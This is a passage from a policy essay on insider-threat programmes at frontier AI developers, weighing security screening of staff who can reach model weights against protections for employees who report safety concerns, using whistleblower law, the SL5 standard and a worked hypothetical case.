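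The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets out in more detail how a company must handle a report. Employers with at least 50 workers must appoint an impartial person or department to follow up reports, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Much like OpenAI's rules for EU staff, the directive normally requires the reporter's explicit consent before their identity is revealed to anyone beyond authorised staff. It also protects any detail that could identify them. The accused also has rights, including the presumption of innocence and a hearing.

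Under the directive, people who report properly are also not liable for how they obtained the information, including by copying documents, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. The directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of that act. An engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office who reports a breach of the AI Act therefore has a stronger claim to secrecy than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same facts.

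The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI, only a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would let employees and contractors take retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor and then to court. It would also protect reports of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, a category that fits Aschenbrenner's memo much better than anything in SB 53.

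All these laws work mainly after an employer has retaliated. An employee who wins in court two years later has still lost the job, and by then colleagues will have decided for themselves whether it is safe to raise concerns.

### Four safeguards and their weaknesses

A company can do more than the law requires, starting with a separate recipient for safety concerns, such as a board committee or an ombudsman, outside security, HR and the team whose work is in question. The security team then never receives the complaint and can't treat it as a warning sign. But many concerns never reach the official recipient. OpenAI prefers staff to raise them in ordinary technical discussion, and someone who argues against a launch on Slack for three months may have no formal report on record. A separate recipient also fails if executives resent staff using it. Aschenbrenner went to board members and, by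 his account, received the warning for doing so.

Anonymity is a second protection. It works better in a large workforce than in a team of six where only one person ran the test that the report describes. Software that can search everyone's messages weakens it further, because investigators can use it to compare a report with what each employee has written and opened. A company that promises anonymity therefore has to forbid using such software to find who made a report, and log what its investigators look up so that someone can check that they comply.

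The third safeguard is to check for recent protected reports before opening any inquiry into a person. It could work like this:

1. The investigator writes down the allegation, the evidence for it and the data they want to search.
2. A custodian outside security, who holds the names of people who have reported concerns, checks whether the employee is one of them.
3. If so, someone outside the management chain that the employee criticised decides whether the evidence would justify an inquiry had there been no report.
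4. If the inquiry goes ahead, a separate reviewer removes messages to lawyers, regulators and the reporting channel before the investigator sees anything.

The last step follows the House Oversight Committee's advice to the FDA to filter out protected communications. The FDA's 2013 interim policy required approval by senior officials, legal advice and a narrow scope. The policy satisfied the inspector general, but the committee's staff thought senior approval was not enough by itself and objected that officials could still read protected messages.

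The check conflicts with anonymity. A custodian who doesn't know that the engineer filed the anonymous report can't protect her from an inquiry. If the custodian sends only some cases to an independent decision-maker, the investigator can guess that those employees have complained. Sending every leak inquiry to that decision-maker would avoid revealing this, but would take more work. The check also covers only formal inquiries. Managers who find it inconvenient can start asking questions themselves, as managers at the FDA did.

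Outside review, the fourth safeguard, helps most when the complaint is about the company. In the dispute over the three researchers, a retired judge or a specialist law firm could read the messages that OpenAI won't publish and report whether they support the dismissals, without either side having to release anything sensitive. But the company would choose and pay the reviewer, and would probably assemble the file. Review after a dismissal also comes too late to prevent it. A reviewer who had to approve the dismissal of anyone who recently reported a safety concern could prevent a mistake, but few companies would want to give an outsider that power.

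### Could a thief use a safety concern as a shield?

Security staff may object that these protections would help a real thief. An engineer planning to copy model weights could file a safety concern the day before starting, then accuse the company of retaliation when it investigates.

None of these protections needs to slow down security measures that apply to everyone. If the engineer's account starts copying weights, security can cut off her access within minutes without knowing whether she has ever complained. The check comes before anyone reads her messages or decides to punish her. An independent decision-maker could easily approve the search of her messages, because the evidence of copying is unrelated to the concern she raised. Under SB 53, the company could use the same evidence to defend dismissing her.

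Filing a concern is also an odd tactic for someone who wants to go unnoticed. Signing it draws attention to her, and if she files it anonymously, she isn't protected unless she later proves that it was hers. Under the EU directive, people who knowingly report false information lose its protection and face penalties.

These protections could delay action against a thief, who might use a plausible complaint to gain a few days while somebody outside security reads the file. A nervous company might also wait longer than the rules require. The decision-maker therefore needs a short deadline, perhaps one working day for suspected theft, and somebody on call at weekends.

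Cases are harder when someone is sincere but has also broken a rule. The FDA's managers had reasonable grounds to suspect a leak, and the scientists had a legal right to complain to Congress. A company in that position can discipline an employee for sending out trade secrets if it would discipline anyone else for the same act, but it still has to investigate the danger she described. When an employee leaks to a journalist, the leak may be both the offence and the warning, so no independent evidence separates them. The company then has to decide based on what she disclosed. Describing a skipped safety test harms the company differently from leaking an unreleased model's code, even if the same confidentiality agreement covers both.

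## Which arrangement suits a frontier AI developer?

Most advice on insider threats is to give security more information, but the safeguards for people who raise safety concerns work by withholding some. A developer therefore has to decide what information its security, HR and safety functions share, when they share it, and who keeps the result. The four arrangements below are ordered from least to most sharing.

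| Arrangement | What passes between functions | What triggers it | Where the combined record sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Nothing routinely | A legal duty or an emergency | Nowhere |
| Referral thresholds | A set fact, such as a leaving date, or the answer to a set question | A report meets a written condition | With the function that receives the referral |
| Case conference | The least that each function thinks the others need to know about one named person | One function names the person and asks for a meeting | With the chair, as a short case note |
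| Hub | Reports, HR records and system logs, continuously | Nothing; the data arrives anyway | In the hub's database |

The narrow teams in earlier sections use referral thresholds. A case conference brings together much the same people as an integrated threat team, usually from security, HR and legal, but they see only information relevant to one case and get no access to each other's files. A company can also combine arrangements, for example by sending a report that meets a threshold to a case conference instead of a single department.

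### One case under each arrangement

Suppose an engineer named Owen has access to an AI developer's model weights. He tells compliance that the company cut short its tests of the next model for dangerous abilities. Three weeks later, on a Monday, his manager tells HR that Owen is furious about losing a promotion. On Tuesday, a friend calls the company's counselling line because Owen has barely slept for two weeks. At eleven on Wednesday night, security software flags that he has copied 3,000 files of training code and test results, but no model weights, to his work laptop.

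In the innocent version, Owen's team is moving its files off an old storage system, and he does his share at night because a new baby keeps him awake. In the guilty version, a rival company has promised him a senior job in return for the code, and he plans to take the weights next week.

| Arrangement | What security knows by Thursday afternoon | Who knows about the safety concern | When Owen's access is limited |
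|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | The copying | Compliance | Only if the copying breaks a rule |
| Referral thresholds | The copying, and whether his manager knows of a work reason | Compliance | Wednesday night, until the manager answers |
| Case conference | The copying and a recent disappointment over promotion | Compliance and an independent reviewer | Wednesday night, until the conference decides |
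| Hub | The copying, the anger and possibly the safety concern | Compliance, and any analyst who has watched his screen | Wednesday night at the latest |

The friend's call should stay with the counsellor in all four arrangements, because it concerns Owen's health and nobody is in danger. If the friend had told HR instead, a hub might have received the concern.

With separate teams, the security analyst sees only the log. Owen's job allows him to open these files, so the analyst may reasonably close the alert. This spares Owen from suspicion if he is innocent. But if he is guilty, HR may warn no one before telling him on Friday that the promotion decision is final, and he could take the weights the following week.

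Suppose the referral thresholds require HR to tell security when anyone with access to the weights resigns, faces discipline or starts an improvement plan. They also require security to suspend copying rights after any unexplained bulk copy and ask the manager whether there was a work reason. Owen's anger meets none of HR's conditions, so HR does not report it. If he is innocent, the manager confirms the storage move and Owen has his copying rights back by ten on Thursday morning. But the manager's truthful answer also clears him if he is guilty, because he has picked a week when copying looks normal. Adding lost promotions to the conditions would cover him, but also everyone else passed over that year.

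In a case conference, security suspends the copying on Wednesday night and meets HR and a lawyer at noon on Thursday, under a chair who works for none of the three departments. They decide whether to restore Owen's rights and whether to search his laptop. HR mentions the promotion and says he has no disciplinary record. An independent reviewer, who knows about the safety concern, must approve any search. Every such search goes to the same reviewer, so the others can't infer from this step that there is a safety concern.

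If Owen is guilty, his grievance and the copying together justify a search, and security finds that the code has gone to a private drive. If he is innocent, HR checks with his manager and the conference clears him that afternoon. But the HR adviser now knows that security suspected him, and may advise on his next promotion. The conference can also fail because each person has to decide what is relevant without knowing what the others know. HR might leave out Owen's remark that the company would regret its decision, because the remark sounded like ordinary bitterness before anyone mentioned the copying.

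A hub receives the manager's complaint on Monday. If it responds as US government hubs normally do, an analyst could have two days of recordings of Owen's screen by Wednesday. If he is guilty, this is the best chance of catching him, because the recordings may show him agreeing to terms with the rival. If he is innocent, they may show his messages to compliance and to a lawyer. The hub would then clear him, but its staff would have read his complaint about the company and might keep the file. If his colleagues find out, the next person who notices a skipped test may well keep quiet.

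Owen's four signs may also share causes. The lost promotion could explain both the anger and the sleeplessness. The safety concern could explain the copying, if he wanted evidence that the company had cut the tests short. If managers refused him the promotion because he had complained, all four signs could follow from that complaint.

Even if security and HR kept their reports separate, security could stop the copying on Wednesday night if it had a rule to suspend unexplained bulk copying. Combining the reports matters on Thursday, when the company has to decide whether to restore Owen's access, search his laptop or offer him help.

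### What the current proposals contain

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out a security baseline for companies that build frontier models in *Foundational Security Practices*. To guard against insiders, it recommends giving people the least access their work needs and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. It also recommends keeping access records up to date, labelling sensitive data, monitoring behaviour for anomalies and training staff to hold each other to account. A security team could do nearly all of this alone, and the list includes no role for HR or legal.

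*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Level 2 introduces protection for whistleblowers. Level 3, meant to withstand disgruntled employees and industrial spies, adds an insider-threat programme and software to detect unusual behaviour. Level 4, meant to withstand most operations by leading intelligence agencies, adds surveillance for insider risk, compulsory reporting of relationships and strict rules on foreign travel.

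This order gives staff a safe way to report abuses before the company starts watching them more closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to constrain an organisation noticeably and level 4 to fundamentally change how it works. They describe what each level would require without recommending that every developer adopt it.

### The SL5 standard

The most detailed proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI developers. Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to the most capable models and critical infrastructure.

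| Level | Vetting | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A disclosure form and background checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; sharing control of critical operations with a second person |
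| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Special custody rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems. But even the lowest level is demanding, because everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. A receptionist would therefore disclose much of the same information as a weight custodian, although the receptionist can do far less damage.

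The draft's insider-threat programme coordinates information security, personnel security, legal, HR and physical security, and can suspend someone's access when signs of risk appear. It doesn't specify how much information the departments share. The underlying NIST text calls for central integration and analysis of information, which suggests a hub, but the SL5 guidance requires only coordination, which a case conference could provide. A separate framework sets the triggers and monitoring techniques. The programme's own text gives no role to occupational health and has no rule for employees who have raised safety concerns.

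Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question and name three laws, but don't explain what difficulty the laws pose. One is California's privacy act. Another Californian law generally requires an employer to get written permission before an outside firm investigates someone's character. The third, an Illinois law, requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as fingerprints.

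However, SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2025), written for American financial firms, describes US law as generally permissive towards employers protecting their assets, with some procedural hurdles, and warns that European law may prohibit some precautions. The two views are compatible, because notices and consent forms are hurdles rather than bans. But most frontier AI developers are based in California, so they can't treat strict state law as an exception.

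Since the SL5 Task Force revised the standard on 4 June 2026, its *Personnel Screening* has described two ways to vet staff. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. Companies could instead run the sensitivity levels without government participation. The task force did not change the joint programme, and its *Open Questions* still includes the doubts about California and Illinois.

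### Proposals to involve the government and regulators

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, draws on interviews with experts from industry, government and civil society and on a workshop with 14 participants. It ranks enhanced government background checks for sensitive staff tenth among its most cost-effective measures. The government could extend its clearance process to some AI researchers, or investigate particular matters, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The agenda also favours continuous monitoring and internal clearances that determine which systems each staff member may access.

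Government clearance investigations cover finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. The agenda accepts that some of these checks wouldn't suit unclassified work. An American employer that routinely asked its current staff about mental health treatment would usually break the disability rules described earlier. The agenda also warns that excessive restrictions could slow research and put off talented recruits. Its list of requirements for a successful vetting programme does not include an appeal for people who fail.

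Regulators could also monitor the programmes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on insider risk to regulators in confidence. A report would explain how the company flags, reviews and responds to worrying behaviour. Where employment and privacy law allow, it would also give the number of people flagged and approximate numbers at each level of access. The paper recommends confidentiality because a published account could help a malicious insider.

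They treat a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety if vetting and deterrence are strong, but that number is hard to interpret. It could mean that staff are trustworthy, that colleagues have stopped reporting, or that the company raised its threshold for flagging people before the report was due. A regulator would also need to know how many concern reports came in, how many people the company cleared, and how it first learned of each confirmed case.

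### The argument for integration

The first argument for combining reports is that harm can happen quickly. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes, so a developer cannot wait for proof. But this speed supports automatic limits on copying more than it supports meetings or shared files, because a thief who can copy the weights without help may have finished before anyone reads a manager's complaint.

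Advocates also argue that the signs of a dangerous employee reach different departments. NPSA found British cases where this happened, but no public evidence shows how often AI developers miss a pattern because the signs are split up.

The combined signs must then distinguish dangerous staff from unhappy ones. They can do this when they have different causes, but Owen's may share one. People at a case conference can ask whether one event explains everything they have heard. A hub's analysts can ask too, but with hundreds of alerts a week they may have little time.

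Advocates have a better argument about staff who need the access they might misuse. Two-person approval makes theft harder, but two people can collude, and it can't stop an engineer from leaving with ideas she remembers. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked spying through people as their greatest concern, but they also worried about employees who let secrets slip in casual conversation or at conferences. Training would help with such slips, but HR records would rarely identify those employees beforehand.

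Integration also depends on the team using what it knows with restraint. A developer could copy the legal and oversight reviews in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), but its executives would probably appoint the reviewers.

The argument justifies having departments confer about a particular person once a serious concern has come up, but it gives much less support to collecting everyone's HR records in case they prove useful.

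### The argument for narrow teams

Narrow teams protect information that people volunteer, and that people could stop volunteering if HR passed everything to security. But nobody has measured how much reporting would fall.

Narrow teams also spare innocent staff from false suspicion. HR's information sometimes clears people, as Owen's work schedule might, but security can usually get such an explanation without integration, by asking one question and not seeing the rest of the file.

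Critics of integration fear that executives could use a combined file against staff who embarrass them. This risk is serious, but keeping teams separate doesn't remove it. The FDA had no hub when it monitored its scientists, and a case conference with an independent lawyer might have stopped the monitoring on the first day. But including HR and legal only helps if they can refuse to approve such monitoring, and a company lawyer may see a critic mainly as a legal risk.

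Finally, a developer can prevent theft without knowing which employees are angry. It can limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold the weights, require two people for sensitive operations, and cut off access when someone leaves. The SL5 draft includes a physical limit on bandwidth that is meant to work even if other protections fail. But current best practice does not reach SL5, and companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate much of AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Until they do, warnings about staff have some value as a second line of defence.

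The argument for narrow teams is therefore strongest for counselling records, private troubles and AI safety concerns. It is weak for leaving dates and disciplinary findings, which security can use without learning much about anyone's private life.

### How far do cleared workplaces compare?

The government has vetting powers that a company lacks. According to RAND, a person needs a government sponsor and official duties that require classified information to get a US clearance. A developer cannot grant clearances itself, even to engineers who handle valuable model weights. Its investigators cannot use intelligence files or other sources closed to private companies. Lying on a government vetting form can be a crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's form may lose only the job.

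A developer should therefore not assume that vetting has removed trained spies. Thiergart and colleagues draw the same conclusion and consider two-person approval particularly important because private vetting is limited. Government help may take years. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies, while the SL5 Task Force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

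Cleared workplaces also offer little guidance on foreign nationals, because the US government grants clearances almost entirely to citizens. AI developers recruit from around the world. An investigator in San Francisco can check an American's former employers and court records much more easily than those of someone who grew up in Chengdu or Isfahan. If missing records count as a risk, foreign staff will look more suspicious than Americans who have behaved similarly. A duty to report foreign contacts could also make them look more suspicious, because someone with family abroad may have contacts to report every week. The SL5 documents list equivalent screening for non-US citizens as unresolved.

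Appeals also work differently. A worker in the American nuclear programme can appeal to a judge outside the site's management, while an engineer at a developer might be able to appeal only to the executives who approved the decision against her. Employment law would help her if she could show discrimination or retaliation, but most American employers can otherwise dismiss people without giving a good reason. The company has less incentive to find out that it was wrong, because a mistake that may end the engineer's career does the company little harm.

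Developers also judge their own critics. So do government agencies, as the FDA case shows, but federal employees can turn to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. A developer's threat team ultimately works for the executives whose launch decisions safety researchers question. Even a fair-minded team would find it awkward to clear someone whose complaint had delayed a release, especially if the team had first heard of that person from an angry executive.

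Nuclear sites limit their strictest checks to particular jobs. This is the part of the comparison that works best, and a developer could do the same without government powers.

### Pooling only for the most dangerous access

These differences make a hub covering the whole workforce hard to justify at an AI developer, but separate teams would give security little chance of recognising the guilty Owen. Referral thresholds are a better arrangement for most staff, with a case conference when a report is serious and one department cannot resolve it. Departments could share more about the few people who can copy the weights or disable the controls around them.

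The earlier worked example, with 30 percent of the errors coinciding, can show what this would gain. Suppose the company checks for the same two signs in only 150 people.

| Group | People flagged by both signs | Innocent people among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff, 1 in 1,000 intending harm | 77 | 75 | 2.3% |
| 150 staff, 1 in 1,000 intending harm | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3% |
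| 150 staff, 1 in 100 intending harm | 2.8 | 2.2 | 19.5% |

Pooling reports only for a smaller group reduces the number of innocent people flagged from about 75 to about two, so the company can look into each case properly. If harmful insiders are concentrated in that group, the flags also become much more accurate; otherwise, their accuracy doesn't change. Such a concentration is plausible, because spies would rather recruit a weight custodian than a receptionist, but the rate of 1 in 100 is invented.

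The limit also misses some insiders. Weights can stay on a few secured machines, but valuable research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting these ideas would require much broader restrictions on daily work. A researcher who knows how to train the next model might never touch the weights, and someone could plant a recorder in a conference room without having access to them. If the company extends pooling to everyone who knows something valuable, pooling will soon cover most of the technical staff.

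A frontier AI developer should reduce access before it increases scrutiny of staff. For example, if 400 engineers can copy the weights and only 60 need to, removing access from the other 340 does more for security than reading their HR files, and it harms nobody's privacy. For the 60 who keep access, security could routinely receive leaving dates, disciplinary findings, declared outside jobs and unexplained access alerts, but not diagnoses, counselling records or a friend's private worries.

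These employees should know the terms before taking the job and be able to move to other work without losing pay. If the company suspends someone's access because of an alert, it should treat the suspension as a precaution, as the nuclear programme does, and let them appeal to somebody outside management. These terms would cost money, but the company could afford them because the group is small.

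The group will probably include some of the people most likely to raise safety concerns. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities sometimes need direct access to the weights, and they are among the first to notice when the company cuts a test short. The closest monitoring would then fall on staff SB 53 is designed to protect. The separate recipient for safety concerns and the independent check before any search therefore matter most for this group.

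### Who should audit the programme?

An audit has to check whether the programme misses threats and whether it treats people fairly. A security firm can test for missed threats, for example by having a volunteer with the right access try to copy dummy weights. It may be less qualified to judge whether managers used the programme against a critic. An employment lawyer or retired judge could assess that by reading a sample of case files, including those of people the company cleared.

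The executives who run the programme should not choose either auditor. A board committee could appoint both and receive their findings directly. Outside firms also have their own interests. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. RAND asked its peer reviewers to check for bias. The recommendation may still be right, but a developer should be wary of an auditor who recommends more monitoring and also sells it.

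The fairness auditor can look for a pattern that no single file would show. Suppose 20 percent of the people with the most sensitive access have raised a safety concern in the past two years, but they are the subjects of seven of the 12 case conferences held in that time. If the subjects were chosen at random, people who had raised concerns would make up seven or more of the 12 about once in 250 times. The auditor should then find out whether these people behaved differently or whether their managers reported them more readily. A similar comparison could show whether foreign staff come under suspicion more often than their behaviour explains.

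With only three conferences, two of them about critics, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the auditor could conclude very little. A small programme would need several years to produce enough cases, and some of those critics might have left by then. A regulator that received confidential figures from every developer could combine them and spot a problem sooner, but every developer would have to define a safety concern and a case in the same way.
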